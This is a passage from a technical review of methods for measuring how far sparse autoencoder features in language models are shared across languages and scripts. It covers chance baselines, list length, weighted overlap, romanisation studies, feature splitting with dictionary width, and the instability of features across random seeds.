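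Even with this test, a feature that only detects "fire" could look like evidence of a shared concept of slang. Kialy and colleagues pooled the uses of all words in each language, and both the English and Hebrew word lists include a word for "fire". If that word is slang more often than the others in both languages, the feature could rank highly in both. Shuffling labels across all words removes this difference in slang rates, so it would not rule out this explanation. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would preserve the difference and so account for it.

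The method would also work for grammar. Researchers could shuffle the labels for "plural" in each language, train new probes, and compare their top 32 features. The features would fire as before, but the probes' weights would no longer follow the plural. Any remaining overlap would show how much of the original overlap comes from features that are simply very active. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report such a test, or any other chance level for their main result.

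#### Comparing different concepts

Another baseline is the overlap between different concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues measured what fraction of their multilingual features two concept values shared. The average was 13.9%, with a spread of 10.7 points. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, which they attribute to the many words that mark both at once. French "il", for example, is masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word.

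These results suggest that the languages share more than generally active features, since those would appear for every concept. However, the 13.9% cannot be subtracted from the 50%, because the 13.9% is the overlap between pooled sets of multilingual features and the 50% is the overlap between lists from single languages. A direct baseline would compare, for example, the English list for plural with the Turkish list for past tense, with 32 features in each.

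The figure for masculine and singular is a reason to interpret results for individual concepts cautiously. If two languages have similar lists for "masculine", some of the shared features may respond to masculine singular pronouns, or to the singular alone. Training probes on sentences balanced for number would reduce this problem.

An earlier neuron study shows why cross-concept baselines are useful. Mueller, Xia and Linzen found that agreement neurons in XGLM overlapped across languages, but no more for the same sentence structure than for different structures. The shared neurons may therefore serve agreement or syntax in general, so the overlap is not evidence that the languages share a mechanism for any particular structure.

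Kryvosheieva and colleagues found something similar within English. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared 15% to 23% of their top neurons. As a control, they replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13%. Some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may therefore come from neurons that respond to any odd or altered sentence.

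#### Finding the highest possible overlap

Low overlap can also result from sampling noise. Ranking the features separately on two samples of English sentences would probably produce somewhat different lists. The overlap between those lists is roughly the highest overlap to expect between English and another language.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured this ceiling by splitting the data for each phenomenon in half. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 4B, as the percentage of the top 1% of neurons that two lists share:

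| Lists compared | Shared |
|---|---|
| Two random lists | 1% |
| Agreement in English and Chinese | 2% |
| Agreement in English and Russian | 10% |
| Two halves of the Russian data | 66% |
| Two halves of the Chinese data | 82% |
| Two halves of the English data | 83% |

The overlap with Russian would therefore be well below 100% even if the set of neurons were perfectly shared. The overlap between English and Chinese is barely above chance. However, both cross-language figures are averages over different kinds of agreement, which often share few neurons even within one language, so the gap between 10% and 66% is not all due to language.

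When Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested only subject-verb agreement in number, overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. That 72% is about as high as the overlap between two halves of the data for a single language.

The treebanks that Brinkmann and colleagues used differ in size and kind of text, so some of their lists are probably noisier than others. A ceiling for each language would help tell whether a low overlap with Turkish, for example, reflects Turkish grammar or an unreliable list.

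### What the choice of k changes

Any choice of list length k is partly arbitrary, since a feature ranked 30th in English and 35th in French counts as shared with k = 40 but not with k = 32. Stańczak and colleagues chose 50 neurons as a compromise between a small probe and a good estimate of how much information the neurons contain.

Suppose that the same ten features lead the rankings in two languages, and that everything below them is different. The Jaccard index then depends almost entirely on k:

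| k | Shared features | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |

The index can also rise with k. If two languages use the same 100 features but noise changes their ranking, short lists will overlap little, but the top-100 lists will be identical. Longer lists also share more features by chance. With 500 candidates, the Jaccard index of two random lists averages 0.03 for k = 32 and 0.15 for k = 128.

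Computing the overlap and its chance level for many values of k would show which of these patterns holds. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their main analyses with the top 0.5% and 5% of neurons and found the same patterns, which makes their choice of 1% less worrying.

### Layer and token pooling

Brinkmann and colleagues took all features from layer 16 because they expected the middle of the model to hold its most abstract concepts. An overlap of 50% there may therefore be higher than the overlap in layers that mainly process spelling or predict the next word, so it cannot be treated as an average for the whole model.

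Another problem is that summing the activation vectors over each sentence lets a probe partly predict the label from sentence length. Suppose a sentence counts as past tense if it contains at least one past-tense word, and each word has a 10% chance of being one. A five-word sentence then has a 41% chance of counting as past tense, and a 20-word sentence has an 88% chance. Features that fire on every token will also have larger sums in the longer sentence, so they help predict the label. The same would happen in other languages, and the lists would overlap because they all contain features that track length.

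Averaging over tokens or training the probes on sentences of equal length would remove most of this cue. Kialy and colleagues avoid it by reading only the target word's tokens. But they count each token separately, and their Hebrew and Russian words average almost two tokens, compared with one in English. Researchers studying grammar could use one vector per word, such as the one at its last token, and would then know which word carries the label.

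### Giving influential features more weight

The Jaccard index treats the first feature on a list and the 32nd alike, even though a few features account for most of the effect on the probe. An alternative is to give each feature a weight equal to its share of the total effect in that language. If a_i and b_i are the shares of feature i in two languages, the weighted overlap is

J_w = (sum of min(a_i, b_i)) / (sum of max(a_i, b_i))

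It is 1 if every feature has the same share in both languages and 0 if no feature matters in both. Take lists of three features with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%:

| What two languages share | Jaccard index | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest feature | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Only the two weaker features | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The plain index is much higher for the second pair of languages, even though a different feature accounts for most of the effect in each of those two languages. The weighted overlap is higher for the first pair. It also needs no cutoff, because adding a feature with almost no effect changes it very little, so the sum can run over the whole dictionary.

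For the grammar features in Llama, weighting by effect might well increase the overlap, because removing the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features did nearly as much damage as removing all of them. But weighting would not correct for features that are active everywhere, and would count them even more heavily if they have large effects in every language. A weighted overlap therefore needs its own baseline from shuffled labels.

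## Overlap among all active features: meaning, language and script

Lists ranked by effect on a probe concern one concept at a time, such as the plural. A second kind of overlap ignores both concepts and effects. Researchers give a model two texts, record which features fire on each, and compare the two sets. For a text s, the active set at one layer is

F(s) = {i : f_i(x) > 0}

where x is the activation vector at a chosen token, often the last one. The overlap between two texts is the Jaccard index of their active sets.

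This measure requires no grammatical annotation, probe or cutoff k, so it works for languages without treebanks. It also includes topics and styles that nobody has labeled. However, it counts features that no later layer uses, and a feature that barely passes its threshold counts as much as the strongest. A high overlap also doesn't show what the texts have in common. An English sentence and its Turkish translation could share many features because both are about football, even if the model represents plurals separately in the two languages.

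### One sentence in four forms

Karne measured this overlap in Gemma-3-27B, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 features. The 300 test sentences came from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script.

A language model reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 4% of the English, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script. The table gives the overlap averaged over all layers.

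| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and its rewording | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian rewording | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

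At layer 31, the average text activates about 22 features. For sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means 12 or 13 shared features, and 0.13 means about five. Two random sets of 22 would share only 0.03 features on average, so most of those five must fire on many different texts. Some may respond to the end of a sentence, because Karne used the vector at the last token, which is usually a full stop. Unrelated sentences end the same way, so the baseline accounts for these features.

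Karne takes the overlap above this baseline as evidence of features for abstract meaning. But the unrelated sentences usually also differ in topic, so the extra shared features may represent only the topic. A stricter test would compare two sentences about skiing that make different claims. The rewordings also keep names and numbers, and the translations keep the tense, so some of the shared features may respond to grammar or to a name. Serbian and Russian are both Slavic, so the 0.50 for language probably overstates the overlap between more distant languages.

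The overlap for meaning alone dips in the first layer or two, peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. The overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and falls through the second half of the model. The overlap between the two scripts stays high until it drops sharply near the output, and the overlap for wording is roughly flat.

The order of the four comparisons is more reliable than the numbers. Dictionaries with 262,144 features and dictionaries with a higher L0 both lowered all the overlaps but preserved their order and how they changed across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, the overlap between scripts averaged only 0.48 but was still the highest. Averaging activations over all tokens also preserved the order, but only last-token activations clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. The results therefore support the claim that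 script matters less than language more strongly than the claim that 73% of features are independent of script.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, compared models of different sizes. It used 30 sentences, machine translation into Serbian, and dictionaries with 65,536 features. The second column of the table shows the average of the results for the two scripts.

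| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other script | Reworded, same script | Unrelated, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script alters the active features less than rewording does, but this holds only for models of 4B parameters or more. In the smallest model, the same sentence in the other script scored only 0.08 higher than an unrelated sentence, compared with 0.44 higher in the largest. A raw overlap of 0.50 therefore needs to be compared with that model's baseline for unrelated sentences.

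### When a shared feature fails to fire

If two equal-sized sets of active features have a Jaccard index of 0.5, about a third of the features active on one text do not fire on the other. This could be because two thirds of the features always fire in both languages and the rest fire in only one, or because every feature active in the first language fires in the second two thirds of the time. Only in the first case could a researcher rely on a shared feature to detect its concept in every sentence.

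In a test of automatic labels, Karne followed individual features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian rewording. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the sentence.

| Layer | English rewording | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
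| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The fourfold gap between Serbian and English occurs at layer 53, where the average Serbian miss rate is 30.1%. At layer 16, the Serbian rate is only 1.4 times the English rate. The ratio is higher at layer 53 mainly because the English rate halves, while the Serbian average rises by less than half. Serbian's miss rate at layer 53 is about twice that of Russian, which was also used to select the features.

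Even at that layer, these features fired on about 70% of the Serbian translations but only about 4% of unrelated Serbian sentences, so they are clearly, though not fully, shared across languages.

Thresholds could explain this pattern. At layer 31, the median active feature had an activation 1.67 times its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 300 reaches 500 on one English sentence and 400 on another. If its encoder gives values 30% lower in Serbian, they fall to 350 and 280, and the feature fires only on the first sentence. The model may still represent the concept in the second sentence. Another feature might also fire in its place, either a more general one, as Karne suggests, or a more specific one, as in feature absorption.

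Miss rates are higher for forms of text with smaller estimated shares of the web. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. By one estimate, Serbian web text is 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The pattern is consistent with features firing less reliably on rarer forms, but four forms are too few to rule out other explanations.

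Some misses reflect an incomplete label rather than a failure to recognise a concept in Serbian. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "policy and government" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about paying for flood-proof houses, better water management and different crops, so its label was already incomplete for English.

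### Sorting features by how evenly they fire

Another approach measures how often each feature fires in each language across a whole collection of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* introduced such a method, called SAE-LAPE, by adapting an earlier one for neurons. It divides a feature's firing rate in each language by the sum of its rates in all languages, which gives proportions p_k that add up to 1. It then computes their entropy:

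H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_L ln p_L)

H ranges from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to ln 15 ≈ 2.71, for one that fires equally often in all 15 languages. If a feature fires on 30% of French tokens, 10% of Spanish tokens and nothing else, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, so H ≈ 0.56.

Features that almost never fire can have extreme entropies by chance, so SAE-LAPE keeps only those that, in at least one language, fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples. Each remaining feature is assigned to every language where its firing rate is at least half its highest rate. The feature in the example would count as specific to French, because 10% is less than half of 30%.

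In Llama 3.2 1B, the study found 540 features specific to one language and 503 shared by at least two, out of about two million across all layers. The features that pass the 98% test mainly represent very common properties of text, such as function words, punctuation and frequent word endings. A feature that fires only on plural nouns would probably fail, since many sentences have no plural noun, and a feature for skiing certainly would. The model could therefore share more than 503 concepts between languages.

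The shared features still reflect how languages are related. English overlapped most with German, the Romance languages overlapped strongly with one another, and so did Russian and Bulgarian. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, in every language. The researchers describe the effect as even across languages, but at the strongest setting perplexity rose by 10% in English and 26% in Turkish.

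### Why romanised text gives a different answer

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used SAE-LAPE to study script and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Karne's. They took FLORES+ sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and used software to convert them into Latin letters. They identified language-associated features separately for the original and romanised texts. The two sets typically had a Jaccard index below 0.3, and the romanised sets shared almost no features with the English ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average index between native and romanised text was about 0.11.

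Much of the disagreement could arise because the studies count different features. Karne includes every feature that fires at the last token, while Verma and colleagues include only features that fire in nearly every sentence of some language. Their criterion includes a feature for Cyrillic letters but excludes one for Olympic athletes.

An invented example shows that both results could be true of the same model. Suppose a text activates 22 features, and changing its script replaces four of them. The two versions then share 18 of 26 distinct features, an overlap of 0.69. If only five of the original 22 are language-associated, including the four that were replaced, and the four new features are also language-associated, the overlap for language-associated features is 1/9, or 0.11.

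Differences in the dictionaries and in feature selection also matter. Verma and colleagues used dictionaries for MLP outputs, which contain only what one layer adds, whereas Karne's covered the residual stream. Verma and colleagues also reran feature selection on romanised data, so a feature that fired in 98% of the Hindi sentences in one run and 97% in the next would leave the list, although its behaviour had barely changed.

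Karne offers another explanation. Software-romanised text is a largely artificial form that models rarely encounter, unlike either Serbian script. Romanisation therefore changes the script and also makes the text less natural. This is less true of Hindi, which many people type in Latin letters, although their spelling usually differs from the software's.

Unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain the low overlap. Verma and colleagues asked models to translate native and romanised sentences into English, and scored the translations by their similarity to a reference:

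| Language | Llama-3-8B, native script | Llama-3-8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The model handled romanised Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic, yet the overlap between native and romanised text averaged only about 0.25. Verma and colleagues conclude that a lack of training data does not explain the low overlap. For Korean and Japanese, however, the model translated so poorly that a lack of training data remains a plausible explanation.

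No published comparison isolates the effect of how natural the script is. Researchers could do this by applying SAE-LAPE to Serbian in both scripts, or by measuring the overlap among all active features for native and romanised Hindi. If the two Serbian scripts also shared few language-associated features, the choice of features would explain most of the disagreement, whereas if they shared many, the naturalness of the script would matter more.

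Verma and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons from the wide hidden vectors inside the MLPs. In both analyses, native and romanised text shared few language-associated units, and romanised text did not resemble English. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9, while for features it stayed low throughout. Shuffling the words in each sentence affected the neurons about equally across languages, but reduced the overlap for features more in several languages with Latin script. Because the study selected neurons by entropy and features by fixed firing rates, these differences do not show that one unit is better than the other.

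### Training on different mixtures of languages

Most of these models were trained mainly on English, so the sharing of features across languages might depend on having one dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. One further model was trained without English.

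Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict MLP outputs instead of reconstructing their input. A feature reads the MLP input at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of activation data from each language, which avoids the English bias of many public SAEs. For each feature, they counted the 16-token sequences in each language in which it fired at least once. They then computed the entropy of these counts, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and gave more weight to features that fired more often.

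In the 12-layer models, average entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so features can fire evenly across languages without a dominant language. But these features need not represent the same thing in every language, since a feature that fires on commas would also have high entropy.

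Harrasse and colleagues found similar entropy across all layers of a four-layer model of the same general type, so their claim that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture is too strong. They suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size, but the smaller model also differed in its training data, which was simple children's stories instead of web text.

As the share of English in the training text rose, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages increased from 77% to 84%. The other languages' features overlapped more with one another, at 89%. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that English becomes a point of convergence when it dominates the training text.

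Language-specific features remained in every mixture. In the last layers, a few features fired on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their own language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the second language much more likely, but a fully correct answer usually required further changes. These features resemble the frequent, language-associated ones that SAE-LAPE selects, and they occur in the same models as the shared middle-layer features.

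## Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size

Every overlap described so far depends on the dictionary's width, which researchers choose before training. In the Serbian study by Karne, a wider dictionary lowered all the overlaps. A wider dictionary adds features for concepts that a narrower one missed, but it also splits some of the existing ones. If a feature splits by language, a concept that looked shared across languages will look language-specific, even though the model hasn't changed.

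### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" when a single feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. They trained SAEs of several widths on the same layer of a small model. In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In the dictionary of 4,096, three features cover the same text. One fires mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more base64 features.

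*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a broad feature as split if several narrower features between them fire on roughly the same inputs as the broad one, but rarely fire together.

A split can reflect a distinction that the model makes. The base64 feature for digits predicts that the next token will not be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The features for letters and digits therefore have slightly different effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues also found clusters of features for Arabic script, so text in one script can occupy several features, even leaving grammar aside. Features in one dictionary can both split and merge in the next, so they do not form a strict tree.

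"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is an ideal list of features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover and smaller dictionaries summarise. On this view, a wider dictionary describes the same list in finer detail. A later update by the same team on the Transformer Circuits Thread left open whether such "true features" exist or whether features are just a useful abstraction.

### Detecting a split with a sparse probe

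Comparing two dictionaries is not the only way to find a split. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splits inside a single dictionary by k-sparse probing, which tests how well k features together can detect a concept:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Keep the k features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone.
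3. Increase k by one and compare the F1 scores of the two probes.

F1 combines precision p, the share of the probe's detections that are correct, with recall r, the share of true cases that it detects: F1 = 2pr/(p + r). If adding a feature to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03, Chanin and colleagues count that feature as part of a split. They chose this threshold after looking at clear cases, where F1 rose by between 0.05 and 0.1.

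In a clear case of splitting from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". If the first detected 85% of all tokens starting with the letter, without false alarms, and the second added another 10%, F1 would rise from 0.92 to 0.97, which counts as a split. For the letter "N", a second feature made almost no difference. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues do not regard splits as a problem in themselves, because both parts are easy to find and some tasks may call for the finer distinction.

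A fixed threshold can miss a split when the data contain many languages. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of plural nouns from 23 languages, and one feature detects all of them except the Turkish ones, without false positives. Its recall is 22/23 and its F1 is 0.978. Adding a perfect Turkish plural feature raises F1 by only 0.022, so the test detects no split. If the data contained only Turkish and one other language in equal numbers, the same addition would raise F1 from 0.67 to 1. The test should therefore use two languages at a time.

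### How a split changes the overlap

In a hypothetical case, researchers keep the four most influential features for the plural in Spanish and in Russian. The two lists share one plural feature, P, and differ in the other three. A wider dictionary might split P by part of speech, into plural nouns, adjectives and verbs, or by language family.

| Dictionary | Spanish list | Russian list | Jaccard index |
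|---|---|---|---|
| One plural feature | P, a, b, c | P, d, e, f | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| P split by part of speech | P₁, P₂, P₃, a | P₁, P₂, P₃, d | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| P split by language family | P_Romance, a, b, c | P_Slavic, d, e, f | 0/8 = 0 |

The model is the same in all three rows, but a researcher using the second dictionary would report that Spanish and Russian largely share a representation of the plural, while one using the third would report that they share nothing.

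The second row also assumes that P's effect is large enough for each of its parts to rank above the other features. If P accounts for 70% of the total effect, each third still has about 23%, more than any of the other features. If P accounts for only 40% and the others for 20% each, the thirds drop to 13% and fall below a, b and c, which leaves only one place for a part of P. The overlap then returns to 1/7, or falls to 0 if Spanish and Russian fill that place with different parts.

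Weighting features by their share of the effect solves half of the problem. If P accounts for 70% of the effect in both languages, the weighted overlap is 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54. Splitting P by part of speech leaves this value unchanged, provided the parts have the same shares in both languages, but splitting P by language family still reduces it to 0.

Real dictionaries do spread the plural over several features. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and found separate features for a plural noun, for a plural subject and for producing a plural verb. Removing such features from a plural subject made the model choose a singular verb, but not all the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb. These features may not be fragments of one feature from a smaller dictionary, since a plural noun and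 an upcoming plural verb are different things to represent. Even in English, then, it can be a mistake to look for a single plural feature.

### Why a wider dictionary is not simply a better one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the only effect of a larger dictionary is a more precise description of the model, in which case researchers could use the largest one available. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no unit is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones).

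They first tested completeness by SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. For each feature i of the larger dictionary, they computed its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one:

c_i = max over j of cos(v_i, u_j)

where v_i is a direction in the larger dictionary and u_j one in the smaller. If c_i was below 0.7, they called the feature novel. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction. Features above the threshold, which they call reconstruction features, usually made it worse, because the SAE now contained the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore swapped these in, removing the similar features from the smaller dictionary at the same time.

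Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructs text containing that phrase unusually badly, which suggests that it lacks the information rather than storing it in a coarser form. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the exact share of novel features depends on the similarity threshold for counting a feature as novel, which had to be lowered to 0.4 for Gemma.

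The test for atomicity started from the unexpected observation that some reconstruction features each resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, so training favours the nine combinations over the six basic concepts.

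To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four of them. It split the direction for "Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

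However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The rest might be noise, or it might be information specific to each feature, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that many features have interpretable parts, so not all features are atomic, but it does not show that the parts are atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set of features, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose one that suits the task. They add that their methods cannot identify the right width, and that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

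This advice is harder to follow when measuring overlap between languages than for steering or detection. Widths can be compared by how well their features steer or detect, but nobody knows the true overlap between Spanish and Russian, so there is no score to choose by. Picking the width with the most overlap would assume that the languages overlap heavily, which is what the measurement is supposed to test.

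A dictionary can also be too small. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a failure called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. "Masculine" and "singular" could plausibly be merged in this way.

### Language as one half of a combination

The argument about blue squares applies to multilingual text if language replaces colour and grammar replaces shape. Representing the 23 languages and 14 concept values in the study by Brinkmann and colleagues separately takes 37 features. Giving every combination its own feature, such as "French plural" or "Turkish dative", would take up to 322. A dictionary of 32,768 features can hold all of these, and it would then need only one active feature instead of two for a plural French noun. Sparsity alone would therefore push a wide dictionary towards language-specific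 grammar features, even if the model adds the same plural direction in every language.

How much features split by language should depend on the training text. If the text is mostly English, the English plural would be among the first combinations of language and grammatical category to get its own feature, while the Turkish dative might never get one. Training on more languages would then make splits by language more likely, and that alone might lower the measured overlap between languages.

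All of this is a prediction, because no published study appears to have tracked a grammatical feature across dictionaries of increasing width to see whether it splits by language. Karne's overlaps fell as dictionary width increased, but they fell in every comparison, including between an English sentence and its rewording, so differences between languages cannot be the only cause.

*ChronoLens* (2026) compares five languages with a crosscoder, an SAE variant with one set of feature activations shared by all the languages and separate decoder directions for each. It warns that a shared mechanism can look language-specific if training splits it among several features. To guard against this, it counts the languages as separated only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many language-specific features as a control version.

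A direct test would take little compute, because Gemma Scope 2 already has dictionaries from 16,000 to 1 million features. Researchers could run k-sparse probes for the plural on pairs of languages at each width. If the probe needs only one feature in the narrow dictionary but two in the wide one, each firing in only one of the languages, the feature has split by language. Researchers would still have to rule out feature absorption, which can also stop a general feature from firing in one language.

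### A different seed gives different features

Even at a fixed width, training does not always produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

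Dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on a layer of Pythia-160M with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement between seeds fell as the dictionaries got wider.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on "the" and similar words in legal text, while the closest feature in the dictionary trained with the other seed fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who used only that second dictionary might never discover the first feature.

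Leask and colleagues found more overlap, with 94% of the features in one GPT-2 dictionary having a close match in another of the same size. They compared only decoder directions and used SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose required encoders to match too and mostly used TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the type of SAE matters a great deal. They trained many SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

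| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between seeds for gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Brinkmann and colleagues used the gated type for their grammar features. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, so findings about individual features in those dictionaries deserve more suspicion.

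Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. The word "substring" appears in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones, while stable features more often respond to phrases and syntactic roles. This suggests that a general plural feature is more likely to be stable than a feature for the Turkish ending "-ler", which is a substring and would be rare in English-heavy text.

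The amount of training data has a similar effect. For Gemma 2 2B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features closely matched one in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction score does not mean that the features would stay the same with more data.

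The overlap between the Spanish and Russian feature lists can still be meaningful even if the features change with the random seed. Both lists come from the same dictionary, so their overlap could be 0.5 under every seed even if the shared features were different each time. Researchers can find out whether the overlap is reproducible only by repeating the measurement with other seeds.

### Redundancy among the strongest features

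Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied more than 600 SAEs and found that splitting affects prominent features as well as obscure ones, which makes it matter more. They start from an ideal in which each concept has exactly one feature, which represents only that concept. They then measure each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on a token.

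Features in the most dominant quarter were slightly harder to interpret. A language model given a feature's description and three examples ranked the examples correctly by activation 61.8% of the time for these features and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small and did not appear in gated or JumpReLU SAEs. The difference in redundancy was clearer. In the median SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (decoder directions with a cosine above 0.7) as the average active feature. A list of the 32 most influential features is likely to include many from this quarter, although dominance is not the same as influence on a probe.

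Zhang and Wang describe a form of redundancy they call feature sharding, in which two features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, a Jaccard index of 0.019. Adding either direction to the model raised the same test word's score by a similar amount, 0.56 and 0.61.

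A Spanish plural feature and a Russian one could be related in this way, with language as the context. Counting which features fire would then show almost no sharing between the two languages, even though both features write nearly the same vector into the residual stream. The pattern is common, since 21.5% of all pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. Zhang and Wang did not test whether language ever separates such pairs.

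### Repeating, grouping and comparing subspaces

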